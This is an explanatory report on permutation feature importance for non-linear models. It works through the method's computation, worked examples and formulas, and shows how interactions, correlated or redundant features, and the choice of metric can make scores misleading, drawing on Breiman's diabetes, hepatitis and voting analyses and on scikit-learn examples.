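# Permutation feature importance for non-linear models: how it is computed, and why a zero does not prove that a feature carries no information

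## How permutation importance is computed and what the number measures

Permutation feature importance measures how much a trained model depends on each of its inputs. An analyst shuffles one input's values across the examples, so that most examples receive a value from another example, and records how much worse the model predicts. A large drop in prediction quality means that the model depended on that input, while no drop means that it did not, at least on those examples and by that measure of quality.

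Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001 for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, defined it for any prediction model. It is mainly used with non-linear models, such as neural networks or forests of several hundred trees, because they have no equivalent of the easily read coefficient that a linear regression gives each input. Computing permutation importance requires only running the model on a table of data, without access to its internals.

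A *feature* is one input of a model: a column in a table, a sensor, or an internal unit whose value passes to a later stage. The *target* is what the model predicts. A *loss* measures how wrong predictions are, averaged over examples. Squared loss averages the squared errors, and predicting the mean outcome minimizes it. Log loss, used for models that output probabilities, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, and predicting the whole distribution of outcomes correctly minimizes it. A *score* is higher when predictions are better. Examples are accuracy and R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for. *Held-out data* are examples not used to train the model.

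### The procedure

1. Train the model and freeze it.
2. Run it on held-out data and record its average loss or its score. This is the baseline.
3. Shuffle the column of one feature, leaving the other columns and the target in place.
4. Run the same frozen model on the altered table and record its loss or score again.
5. Subtract, so that a positive number means that shuffling did harm: new loss minus baseline loss, or baseline score minus new score.
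6. Restore the column, repeat the shuffle several times, average the differences, and go on to the next feature.

*Permutation feature importance*, a page in the user guide of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, outlines essentially this procedure. The method never retrains the model, so it takes little computation. Shuffling also preserves the feature's average, spread and individual values, which filling the column with zeros would not. It breaks only the match between values and rows. This removes the feature's relation to the other features as well as to the target, so a shuffled table can contain combinations of inputs that never occur in reality.

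### Six rows by hand

The reference page for the library's function, scikit-learn's *permutation_importance*, has an example small enough to check on paper. Six rows have the targets 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Column A is identical to the target. Two further columns contain the number 9 in every row. A logistic regression fitted to these rows predicts 1 when A is 1 and 0 when A is 0, so its accuracy is 100%. (It is scored here on its own training rows, which is acceptable in a toy.) One possible shuffle of column A looks like this:

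| Row | Target | A | Prediction | A after the shuffle | New prediction | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

Accuracy falls from 6/6 to 4/6, so this shuffle gives an importance of 1/3. Another shuffle could give a different value, because the three ones can be arranged in the six rows in 20 ways. One arrangement leaves every prediction correct, nine lower accuracy by 1/3, nine lower it by 2/3, and one makes every prediction wrong. Across all 20, the mean importance is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.22. With ten random shuffles, scikit-learn gives a mean of 0.4666 and a standard deviation of 0.2211.

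The two columns of nines score exactly 0 because shuffling a constant column changes nothing. A column of varied, informative numbers would also score exactly 0 if the fitted model ignored it.

### The formula

A shuffle of a finite table approximates a quantity defined on the whole population. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, write it as

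importance of feature j = E[ L(Y, f(X′ⱼ, X₋ⱼ)) ] − E[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

Here f is the trained model, L the loss, Y the target, X the full set of features, and X₋ⱼ all the features except j. E is the average over the population. X′ⱼ is a draw from feature j's own distribution, independent of the target and the other features. The first term is the expected loss when feature j is replaced by such a draw, and the second is the expected loss on the intact data.

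Fisher and colleagues divide the loss after permutation by the original loss, where others subtract, and call the result model reliance. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles when the feature is permuted. The ratio has no units, which helps to compare models whose losses are on different scales. It is undefined for a model that makes no errors, so this report uses the difference for the perfect models below.

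They also replace the random shuffle with every pairing of one row's feature value with another row's remaining entries. In the six-row table, each row receives A from each of the five other rows, three of which have the wrong value, so the estimated importance is 0.6. Random shuffles average 0.5 because they leave a value in its own row one time in six. With thousands of rows, the difference is negligible.

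### Choices that change the answer

The choice of loss or score matters most, because importance is the change in that number. Suppose that shuffling a feature lowers the probability given to the correct class from 0.9 to 0.7. The predicted class stays the same, so the importance measured by accuracy is 0, but log loss on that example rises from 0.11 to 0.36. The scikit-learn guide gives a milder example, using a linear model of diabetes data. Four features had importances more than two standard deviations above zero when measured by R² or squared error: a blood-serum measurement, body mass index, blood pressure and sex. Sex dropped off the list when importance was measured by percentage error. According to the guide, the choice can be critical for classifiers when one class is rare.

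Whether to use training data or held-out data depends on what the analyst wants to know. According to Dankers in *PFI*, training data show which features the model has learned to use, including those it uses only because it memorised accidents of the sample, while held-out data show which features help it on new cases. The scikit-learn documentation example *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* adds two columns of random noise to the Titanic passenger list and trains a random forest to predict who survived. The forest is right on 100% of the training rows and 81.4% of the held-out rows. Both noise columns score close to zero on the held-out rows but clearly higher on the training rows. When every final branch of the trees has to cover at least 20 passengers, training accuracy falls to 81.0%, held-out accuracy rises to 83.2%, and the noise columns score lower on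 the training rows than before.

Dankers saw the same pattern with useful features. In simulated data with four independent features, a reasonably tuned model had loss ratios of up to 2.4 on held-out data and up to 4 on training data. When the model was allowed to overfit, the training ratios rose much further, but the held-out ratios barely changed and the features stayed in the same order. Held-out data are better for judging whether a feature carries information, because a high importance score on training data can come from noise alone.

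scikit-learn's function shuffles each feature five times by default. Averaging over repeats reduces the noise from shuffling, but not the error from having a limited sample of rows. In *FORTE*, Arun, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between more repeats and more rows on a ranking model at Pinterest. They shuffled 381 groups of features ten times each, on 15,000 rows and again on 150,000. With ten times the rows, the typical standard deviation between shuffles fell by a factor of 2.6 to 3.2, close to the square root of ten. Averaging ten repeats on the smaller sample would reduce shuffle noise about as much with the same amount of computation. But a single shuffle of 150,000 rows produced a feature ranking closer to the one from 1.5 million rows than ten shuffles of 15,000 did. They therefore use more rows with a single shuffle, and keep three to five repeats for small samples.

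Some details of the calculation depend on the software package and are not made explicit. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, read the code of four popular random-forest packages and found three definitions in use. The definitions differ in whether they score the whole forest or each tree separately, and in whether they use a separate test set or the rows left out of each tree's training sample. The three converge to different values as the amount of data grows, so they estimate different quantities, although people use them interchangeably.

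### Why a score can be negative

A negative score means that the model predicted better with the feature shuffled. This is often due to chance. If a model has fitted to a column of noise, the original and shuffled columns are equally useless for predicting new data. The expected importance is therefore zero, and the score from a finite sample will land above or below it.

A negative score can also be a real effect, which happens when the model has learned the wrong sign for a feature. Suppose the target is −X, where X is a standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1), and the model predicts X. On the original data, the error is 2X and the average squared loss is 4. When an independent draw replaces X, the loss is 2. The importance is therefore −2 and the ratio is 0.5, so this model predicts better from a random value than from the true one. Fisher and colleagues use a wrongly learned sign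 to explain ratios below 1. They add that such models are typically suboptimal, because often some other model ignores the feature and does at least as well.

Negative scores are not rare in large systems. For the Pinterest model, which predicts several user actions at once, Arun and colleagues list 176 feature groups that, when shuffled individually, improved predictions of whether a user would open a pin for a closer look. (They use the opposite sign convention, so these improvements appear as positive numbers.) The sign can also depend on the metric. Shuffling a set of 189 groups together improved that same prediction on two metrics, but for click-throughs it improved one of those metrics by 2.0% and worsened the other by 3.8%.

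### Three non-linear cases

Correlation measures only how well a straight line fits, but permutation importance can also reflect non-linear relationships. Three small cases show why. In each, the inputs are independent of one another and the model computes the target exactly.

In the first example, X is standard normal and the target is Y = X². X and −X give the same target, so their contributions to the covariance cancel and the correlation between X and Y is exactly 0. After shuffling, the model outputs the square of an unrelated draw X′. Its average squared error is E[(X² − X′²)²], which is twice the variance of X². For a standard normal variable, E[X⁴] = 3 and E[X²] = 1, so the variance of X² is 3 − 1 = 2 and the importance is 4.

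Suppose the target is the product Y = X₁·X₂ of two independent standard normal inputs. Neither input correlates with the target, because the other input is negative half the time, which reverses the relation. Replacing X₁ with a shuffled value X′₁ produces an error of (X₁ − X′₁)·X₂. The average of (X₁ − X′₁)² is 2 and the average of X₂² is 1, so the importance of X₁ is 2. By symmetry, the importance of X₂ is also 2.

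In the extreme case, exclusive-or, the target is 1 when two fair coin flips, coded 0 and 1, differ and 0 when they agree. Given only one flip, the target is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but a perfect model with both flips is right 100% of the time. Shuffling either column gives the model the wrong value for that flip half the time. Each wrong value reverses its prediction, so accuracy falls to 50%. Ewald and colleagues, who use this example, note that under log loss the importance is infinite, because the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong answer in half the cases.

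The table compares the cases under squared loss. The "alone" column shows how much a model trained only on that feature improves on the best constant prediction. The "without" column shows how much the loss rises when a new model is trained on all the other features.

| Target | Correlation | Alone | Without | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X² | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| X₁·X₂ (either input) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
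| Exclusive-or (either bit) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Permutation importance can detect interactions because it shuffles one feature and leaves the others unchanged. The model still multiplies or compares the two interacting inputs, but one of them now has shuffled values. A method that scores each feature separately would discard both bits of an exclusive-or.

Permutation importance can detect a feature's relation to the target only if the model has learned it. When a straight line is fitted to Y = X², the best line is flat and predicts 1 for every X. Shuffling X then changes nothing, so its importance is exactly 0, although X determines Y completely. The same happens with exclusive-or if the model can only add a separate contribution from each bit, because its best prediction under squared loss is a constant 0.5. The scikit-learn guide warns that features of low importance to a bad model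 could be very important to a good one, and advises checking how well the model predicts before computing importances. This check helps, but a model can predict well overall and still have missed one feature.

### Twice the total index

In every row of the table, the last number is double the one before it. This holds in general for independent features. The relationship involves the *total index*, a quantity from sensitivity analysis, which studies how variation in a system's inputs produces variation in its output. A feature's total index is the variance in the target that remains, on average, once all the other features are fixed. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) describes it as the feature's main effect plus all the interactions that involve it. Many texts divide it by the target's total variance to get a share.

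*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a perfect model under squared loss, permutation importance is twice the total index when features are independent. A perfect model has no loss on intact data, so the importance equals the loss after the shuffle, which is the average squared difference between f(X) and f(X′ⱼ, X₋ⱼ). With the other features held fixed, these two outputs are independent draws from the same distribution, so their average squared difference is twice the variance of that distribution. Averaging over the other features gives twice the total index.

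The identity still holds when the target contains unpredictable noise, provided that the model has learned the true average outcome for every combination of inputs. The noise adds the same amount to both losses and cancels in the subtraction. In *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) show that when the target is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, plus noise, the importance of a feature is twice the variance of its term, which gives the 4 for X².

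In the first case, a model without X could predict the mean, 1, every time and have a squared loss of 2. The shuffled model has a loss of 4 because it still uses the shuffled values as if they were correct. Permutation importance therefore measures the increase in loss from feeding a fixed model wrong values, which is larger here than the increase from not having the feature at all. When features depend on one another, the first increase can be far more than twice the second. It is never smaller, because a model that receives random draws for one feature is in effect predicting from the other features alone, so on average it cannot beat the best possible model that uses only those features.

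### Why the scores do not add up

The importances of individual features can sum to more than their joint importance, so they can't generally be read as shares of a whole. For Y = X₁·X₂, the two scores sum to 4. Shuffling both columns together, with the same reordering, gives a score of 2, because the model's output becomes an unrelated draw from the target's own distribution. Shuffling either input alone destroys the interaction between them, so each score includes the interaction in full and the sum counts it twice. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) makes the same point about total indices. With a plain sum, Y = X₁ + X₂, there is no interaction, so the individual scores of 2 add up to the joint score of 4.

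In real examples, the sum of the individual importances can be too high or too low. In scikit-learn's diabetes model, the top four importances, measured in R², are 0.204, 0.176, 0.088 and 0.056. They sum to 0.524, while the R² of the whole model is 0.356. Part of the excess comes from the doubling just described. Redundant features can lower the sum, because when only one is shuffled, the model can still get much of the same information from the others. At Pinterest, Arun and colleagues added up the individual effects of 189 feature groups on one prediction and got an improvement of 6.55%, but shuffling all the groups at once gave an improvement of 3.08%. On another output, the individual effects summed to a loss of 10.7%, while the joint shuffle produced a gain of 2.0%. They use the individual scores only to shortlist features for removal, then test the shortlist as a group.

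Some methods, such as Shapley values from game theory, require the features' scores to sum to the total. A feature's Shapley value averages what it contributes over every possible subset of the other features, and the sum requirement is one of the defining axioms. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) argues that this axiom may be undesirable when features are correlated or interact. In its example with two correlated features, only one of which affects the target, the Shapley method also gives some credit to the other.

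### Four questions that one number cannot settle

People compute permutation importance for different reasons, and some of those reasons call for another measurement.

Permutation importance measures how much one trained model relies on a feature, given a particular loss and data set. This reliance is a property of the model, so another model with the same accuracy may rely on other features.

A feature carries marginal information if it reveals something about the target when nothing else is known, which means that the two are statistically dependent. One check is a single-feature refit, which trains a new model on that feature alone and compares its loss with that of the best constant prediction. The result again depends on the loss. In the product example, X₁ doesn't improve predictions under squared loss, because the average of Y is 0 whatever X₁ is. But a large X₁, positive or negative,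 makes extreme values of Y more likely, and a model could use that to reduce its log loss.

A feature's conditional information is what it reveals about the target beyond what the other features already reveal. A leave-one-out refit trains a new model without the feature and compares its loss with that of the full model. Fisher and colleagues point out that this comparison involves two models, so it does not measure how much either of them relies on the feature. Conditional permutation importance keeps the original model and replaces the feature's values with ones that are plausible given the other features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues hold that importance should measure conditional information, so a feature should score zero exactly when it adds nothing to the others.

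A feature can have conditional information about the target without having marginal information, and vice versa. When the target is the exclusive-or of two bits, neither bit alone helps predict it, but each determines it once the other is known. Ewald and colleagues pair this example with the reverse case, in which the target equals X₁ and X₂ is a slightly noisy copy of X₁. X₂ predicts the target very well on its own but adds nothing once X₁ is known. Whether a given model relies on X₂ depends on how its training went.

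Which kind of information matters depends on the purpose. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has data on several biomarkers and a disease outcome. The doctor needs marginal information to learn which biomarkers are associated with the disease, and conditional information to decide whether a particular test is worth ordering when the other results are already in. They argue that no single importance score can give insight into both. In their data on 731 days of bicycle rentals, they used a random forest with an R² of 0.90 on test data. Four features, including temperature and humidity, were in the top six by both permutation importance and leave-one-out refits, but the two methods ranked them differently.

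In neural networks, the features of interest may be internal values that one part of the network computes and another part receives. To test whether these values encode a property, researchers train a *probe*, a small separate model that reads the property from them. An *ablation* tests whether the network relies on an internal component by removing or replacing it and recording how the output changes. Shuffling a component's values across examples is one form of ablation. A probe can succeed where an ablation changes nothing, because a network may compute something that its output never uses.

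## Breiman's diabetes and voting data: the first scores and the first warning

In *Random Forests* (2001), Breiman presented permutation importance as a first step towards understanding how a forest makes its predictions. He tried it on two small data sets, one about diabetes and one about votes in the US House of Representatives. He also trained new forests on only the highest-scoring variables (his word for features). In the diabetes data, one high-scoring variable added almost nothing to what another already provided.

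### Out-of-bag examples

A decision tree classifies an example by testing its variables in sequence, such as whether blood glucose exceeds some level. In a random forest, many trees vote on the class. Breiman trained each tree on a *bootstrap sample*, a random draw from the training examples in which the same example can appear more than once. At each branching point, the algorithm could choose only from a few randomly picked variables, or just one in some forests. This randomness makes the trees differ, so their errors partly cancel in the vote.

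Each tree's bootstrap sample misses about a third of the training examples. These *out-of-bag* examples serve as held-out data for that tree. Breiman used 1,000 trees to compute importance, so each example was out-of-bag for roughly 370 of them. The error of those trees' majority vote estimates the forest's error on new cases, so he needed no separate test set.

After growing each tree, Breiman shuffled one variable among that tree's out-of-bag examples, ran them down the tree and saved the predicted classes. He repeated this for every variable. Once all the trees were grown, he found the class with the most votes for each example when a given variable was shuffled, and compared it with the true class. The variable's score was the percentage increase in the error rate over the ordinary out-of-bag error rate. If the error rate rises from 20% to 25%, the score is 25%, and if it triples, the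 score is 200%.

Each tree gets its own shuffle, so this score differs from one based on a single shuffled table. Suppose that one variable completely determines the class, that 60% of examples belong to class A and 40% to class B, and that every tree has learned the rule. With a single shuffle, all trees receive the same shuffled values, and the forest misclassifies 48% of examples. With a separate shuffle for each tree, about 60% of the trees vote for class A on every example. The majority is almost always A, so the error is 40%, the same as for a forest that lacks the variable and always predicts the larger class.

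The widely used R package randomForest now computes importance differently. According to its documentation on R-universe, it takes the rise in error for each tree separately, averages these rises over the trees and divides by the standard deviation of the differences. In the example above, the average error with the variable shuffled would again be 48%, because each tree is scored separately and a majority vote cannot correct the errors that the wrong values cause.

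### Diabetes: a high score without added information

The diabetes data contain eight measurements for each of 768 women of Pima heritage. Breiman refers to the measurements by number. In the order of the data file, variable 2 is plasma glucose in a glucose tolerance test, variable 6 is body mass index and variable 8 is age.

Glucose had by far the highest importance, followed by age and then body mass index. To check these scores, Breiman trained forests on glucose alone and on glucose plus one other variable. He repeated the glucose-only run 100 times, leaving out a random 10% of the data each time to measure the error. For comparison, the first row of the table shows the error from predicting that nobody has diabetes.

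| Variables used | Test error |
|---|---|
| None | 34.9% |
| Glucose (2) | 29.7% |
| Glucose and age (2 and 8) | 29.4% |
| Glucose and body mass index (2 and 6) | 26.4% |
| All eight | 23.1% |

Age had a higher score than body mass index, but adding age to glucose lowered the error by only 0.3 percentage points, while adding body mass index lowered it by 3.3 points. Someone choosing a second variable by score would have picked the less useful of the two.

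Breiman explained this with two identical variables that both predict the outcome well. The trees pick each about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the error by the same amount, and they get equal scores. But a forest that already has one copy gains nothing from the other. (Redundancy can also lower both scores.) He concluded that age carries some of the same information as glucose.

Breiman tries to explain why variable 6 "seems important, yet is no help once variable 2 is entered", but he evidently meant variable 8. The error rates show that variable 6 did help and variable 8 did not, and a few lines later he names the 8th variable as the one that overlaps with the second.

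The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Breiman reports no direct measure of how much age and glucose overlap. He added age to glucose alone, so the result doesn't show how much age adds to the other seven variables together. Age might matter more in combination with the number of pregnancies, for example. A leave-one-out refit or conditional permutation would address that question. Breiman also grew the trees to full size without pruning. Such trees tend to fit noise when they have only one or two variables to split on, so another kind of model might predict better from glucose and age.

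Breiman also repeated the importance calculation with a forest whose trees split on random combinations of three variables, and the relative sizes of the scores stayed fairly stable. This makes the ranking less likely to be an accident of one forest, but the scores are still no better a guide to added information, because age will score high in any forest that relies on it.

### Hepatitis: two variables that can replace each other

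*Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) reports a clearer case of overlap in data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Breiman trained a random forest on 19 variables to predict survival. Its error was 12.3%, compared with 20.6% for predicting that everyone survives. Variables 12 and 17 stood out in the permutation scores. A forest trained on either one alone had an error of 14.3%, and a forest trained on both did no better. The two variables were highly correlated, and their relations to the predicted probability of death looked similar.

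Using one variable reduced the error by 6.3 percentage points from the baseline, while using all 19 reduced it by 8.3. One variable therefore accounts for about three quarters of the improvement, so Breiman somewhat overstated the result when he concluded that a single variable, either 12 or 17, provided "virtually all of the predictive capability". Still, variables 12 and 17 both received high scores for what is largely the same information.

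The overlap also helped to explain an earlier result. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron had drawn 500 bootstrap samples from the same data and selected the important variables in each. None of the four variables chosen in the original analysis appeared in more than 60% of the samples, and they warned against taking that selection too seriously. Breiman thought that neither variable 12 nor variable 17 appears consistently because they stand in for each other, so a model that includes one tends to omit the other. Diaconis and Efron listed the selected variables for ten samples, and one or the other appears in seven of them.

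Breiman also shuffled the inputs of a logistic regression trained on the hepatitis data. Neither variable 12 nor variable 17 had one of the three highest permutation scores. Yet a logistic regression trained on variable 12 alone had an error of 15.7%, lower than the 17.4% of the regression that used all 19 variables. The full regression had done only slightly better than the baseline, and Breiman suggested that this might explain why it missed the important variables.

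### Votes: one variable almost as good as sixteen

The second data set in *Random Forests* records how 435 members of the House, 267 Democrats and 168 Republicans, voted on 16 key issues in 1984. The task is to predict a member's party. Shuffling vote 4 tripled the forest's error, and no other vote stood out nearly as much. Breiman then trained a forest on vote 4 alone. Its test error was 4.3%, about the same as the 4.1% he lists elsewhere in the paper for all 16 votes, a difference of less than one member in 435.

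Vote 4 was on freezing physicians' fees. According to Jeff Schlimmer's documentation for the data, *1984 United States Congressional Voting Records Database* (1987), 92% of the members who voted for the freeze were Republicans, and 99% of those who voted against it were Democrats.

Breiman's result suggests that the other fifteen votes also carry substantial information about party. Shuffling vote 4 tripled the error, so if the error was about 4% before the shuffle, it was about 12% afterward. Predicting that every member is a Democrat would be wrong 38.6% of the time. The forest could only have done so much better than that by using the other votes.

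Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, had already tested this directly by comparing single-variable rules with full decision trees. He trained both on two thirds of the members, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 25 random splits. He did this once with all sixteen votes and once without the fee freeze vote.

| Votes available | Accuracy of a rule using one vote | Accuracy of a full decision tree |
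|---|---|---|
| All sixteen | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| All except the fee freeze | 86.8% | 89.4% |

Without the fee freeze vote, the remaining fifteen votes still gave 89.4% accuracy, against 61.4% for always predicting the larger party. Adding them to the fee freeze vote improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Together, the fifteen votes carry a lot of information about party on their own (marginal information) but very little once the fee freeze vote is known (conditional information).

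Individual votes differ widely in how well they predict party on their own. On the budget resolution, 91% of those in favour were Democrats and 83% of those against were Republicans, so this vote is a good predictor by itself. On cost sharing for water projects, Democrats made up 62% of both sides, almost exactly their share of the House, so that vote alone is almost useless for predicting party. Neither vote can add much to the fee freeze vote, but the budget vote is redundant, while the water vote is uninformative on its own. Low permutation scores for both would not show this difference.

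### The other importance score that forests report

Random-forest software commonly offers a second measure, *impurity-based importance*, also called Gini importance, which requires no shuffling. Gini impurity measures how mixed the classes are in a group of examples. It is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares, so it is 0.5 for a group split evenly between two classes and 0 for a group with only one class. During training, the algorithm chooses the split that lowers impurity the most. A variable's importance is the total reduction from all the splits that use it, averaged over the trees. Because the training examples determine both the splits and the score, even splits that fit noise add to a variable's importance.

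Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated 120 examples with five variables unrelated to the outcome. One variable was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Across 1,000 simulations, impurity-based importance strongly favoured the continuous variable and those with many categories, because they offer more ways to split the data. Two categories can be divided into two groups in only one way, four categories in 7 ways, and twenty in 524,287. The more splits the algorithm can try, the more likely one of them is to look good by chance.

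Importance scores computed on training data can be misleading, as the diabetes data show. In an example from SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, all eight variables have positive impurity-based importance on the training data, but only glucose has positive importance when the same measure is computed on out-of-bag examples. The family-history score for diabetes appears in more splits than any other variable, 2,005 against 1,341 for glucose, yet it has the lowest out-of-bag importance of the eight.

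In the simulations by Strobl and colleagues, the mean permutation importance of every uninformative variable was close to zero, so the scores did not have this bias on average. But the scores of variables with many categories varied more from one simulation to the next, because the trees chose those variables more often and nearer the top, where shuffling affects more examples. In a single run, such a variable could get a clearly positive or negative score by chance.

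This variation can hide a real effect. In a second set of simulations, the two-category variable influenced the outcome. When the probability of a positive outcome was 30% in one category and 70% in the other, the standard forest gave that variable the highest unscaled permutation score in 92.8% of runs. When the probabilities were 45% and 55%, it did so in only 19.4% of runs, about as often as if one of the five variables were picked at random. Strobl and colleagues recommended training the forest on samples drawn without replacement and having its trees choose variables with a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories. This forest ranked the two-category variable first in 99.4% of runs with the strong effect and 37.0% with the weak one.

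## A cancer classifier in which no feature seems to matter: redundant inputs

Every feature in an accurate model can have a permutation importance close to zero, even though the model must get its accuracy from some of them. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* demonstrates this with a random forest that classifies breast tumours as malignant or benign. The forest classifies about 97% of new cases correctly, but shuffling any single feature lowers its accuracy by at most 0.012. Redundancy pushes all the scores down here, whereas in Breiman's argument about two identical variables, both scored high although the second added nothing.

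### Thirty measurements of the same cells

The dataset contains 569 tumours, 212 of them malignant. The 30 features come from ten properties of the cell nuclei in a tissue sample, such as radius, perimeter, area and smoothness. Each property appears as an average over the nuclei, a standard error and a "worst" value, which is the mean of the three largest. Many of these features carry much of the same information. A nucleus is roughly round, so its radius nearly determines its perimeter and area, and the average and worst values tend to rise together.

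The developers trained a forest of 100 trees on 426 of the tumours and tested it on the other 143. Always predicting "benign" would be right about 63% of the time, so the features together add about 34 percentage points of accuracy. The developers then shuffled each feature ten times. On the training rows, the largest drop in accuracy was 0.012, or about five tumours out of 426. On the test rows, where one tumour changes accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, the changes looked like chance. Importance is usually higher on training rows than on held-out rows, so the choice of rows doesn't explain the near-zero values.

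The forest's impurity-based importances are not all close to zero. According to scikit-learn, they are fairly trustworthy here because all the features have many distinct values and the forest doesn't overfit. But the library scales these scores to sum to 1, so they could not all be close to zero whatever the data. They give each feature a share of the total without measuring how much accuracy depends on it.

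### Ten copies of one signal

A small calculation shows how redundancy produces near-zeros. Let the target be a signal S with variance σ², and let each of m features be an exact copy of S. A model that averages the m copies predicts perfectly. Shuffling one copy puts an unrelated draw S′ in place of S in one of the m terms, so the prediction is off by (S − S′)/m. The average of (S − S′)² is 2σ², which gives

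importance of one copy = 2σ²/m²

With ten copies, shuffling one raises the loss by 0.02σ², so the ten separate scores add up to only 0.2σ². Shuffling all ten together replaces the prediction with an unrelated draw and raises the loss by 2σ², a hundred times as much as shuffling one. The joint shuffle has to use the same reordering for every column. If each column were reordered differently, the model would average ten unrelated draws that partly cancel, and the loss would rise by only 1.1σ².

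Any set of weights that sums to 1 gives the same perfect predictions as averaging on unpermuted data, but the importance of a copy depends on its weight w and equals 2w²σ².

| Model | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each of copies 3 to 10 | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 0.02σ² | 0.02σ² | 0.02σ² | 2σ² |
| Copy 1 only | 2σ² | 0 | 0 | 2σ² |
| 3 × copy 1 − 2 × copy 2 | 18σ² | 8σ² | 0 | 2σ² |

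As long as the copies stay identical, these models are equally accurate on any held-out data. In the second model, nine copies have an importance of exactly zero, although refitting on any one of them alone would reduce the loss from σ² to 0.

The training method determines which of these models an analyst gets. The lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, tends to keep one feature from a correlated set more or less at random, according to earlier work that Gregorutti and colleagues cite. A random forest behaves more like the average. Each split in the cancer forest can use only one of about five randomly picked features (the square root of 30), so when the best measure of nucleus size is not among them, another often takes its place.

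Voting can then reduce a near-zero importance to exactly zero. Suppose that ten copies of a perfectly predictive feature each determine the output of a tenth of the trees. Shuffling one copy makes at most a tenth of the trees wrong on any example, and the rest outvote them. Every copy therefore has an importance of 0 when measured by accuracy, even though the forest is always right and uses no other features. Log loss would still rise, because it depends on the share of trees that vote for the correct class. The cancer example measures accuracy, so its scores may be so small partly because most tumours are far from a tied vote.

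### Features that overlap only partly

Real features are rarely exact copies of each other, and Gregorutti and colleagues worked out what happens when they are only partly correlated. Their rule for additive models, that a feature's importance is twice the variance of its term, still holds. Shuffling one feature leaves the other terms unchanged, so they cancel in the difference between the shuffled and original predictions. Correlation affects importance only by changing how much weight the best model gives each feature.

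They obtained an explicit formula for features and a target that follow a joint normal distribution. Suppose that all of them have variance 1, and that each of m features has correlation r with the target and correlation c with each of the others. The best model is then linear, with a coefficient of r/(1 − c + mc) for every feature, so

importance of each feature = 2 · (r / (1 − c + mc))²

When c = 0, this is 2r² for any number of features. As c approaches 1, it approaches 2r²/m², which matches the result for copies. The table uses r = 0.7 and c = 0.5, the values from one of their simulations. The same model gives the score for shuffling the whole group and the share of the target's variance that the features explain.

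| Features in the group | Importance of each | Importance of the group | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 1.31 | 65% |
| 5 | 0.11 | 1.63 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.03 | 1.78 | 89% |
| 62 | 0.001 | 1.93 | 96% |

Each added feature improves the model and lowers every feature's score, even though each feature's correlation with the target stays at 0.7. In simulations with forests of 1,000 trees and groups of 2 to 62 features, the measured importances followed the formula. These simulations matter because Gregorutti and colleagues had no proof that a forest's scores converge to the theoretical values when features are correlated.

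The formula accounts for two effects that Toloşi and Lengauer reported in 2011 in experiments with correlated features. A good predictor that is strongly correlated with other features can score lower than a weaker predictor that is not, and scores depend on the size of the correlated group. In an example from Gregorutti and colleagues, two features each have a covariance of 0.7 with the target and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Four more features each have a covariance of 0.6 with the target and are independent of all the others. The formula gives the two best predictors 0.27 each and the four weaker ones 0.72 each. If the analyst removes one of the best two and retrains the model, the other's score rises to 0.98, the highest of the remaining five.

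Correlated features aren't always redundant, though. Suppose two features each have a correlation of 0.2 with the target and −0.9 with each other. Either one alone explains 4% of the target's variance, but together they explain 80%, because most of their variation cancels when the model adds them, and what remains is closely related to the target. Each has an importance of 8, compared with 0.08 if they were independent. Gregorutti and colleagues call it surprising that negative correlation raises importance, and explain that the model needs both features.

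### Keeping one feature from each cluster

The scikit-learn example removes redundant features from the cancer data before training. It first computes the Spearman rank correlation between every pair of features, which measures how consistently one rises or falls as the other rises. The distance between two features is one minus the absolute value of their correlation. Hierarchical clustering starts with each of the 30 features in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. (The example uses Ward's method, which chooses the merge that adds least to the spread within clusters.) The developers inspected the resulting tree of merges, cut it at a distance of 1 and kept the first feature in each cluster.

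A new forest trained on the retained features again had a test accuracy of 97%. With 143 test tumours, two accuracies that both round to 97% can differ by at most one correctly classified tumour. The discarded features therefore added very little to the retained ones, at least for a forest of this kind. The example ends by plotting the new forest's permutation importances on the test rows, without listing the values. Each score is for a feature that represents its cluster. Mean radius was kept because it is the first column in the table, so a high score for it would not show that radius matters more than perimeter or area.

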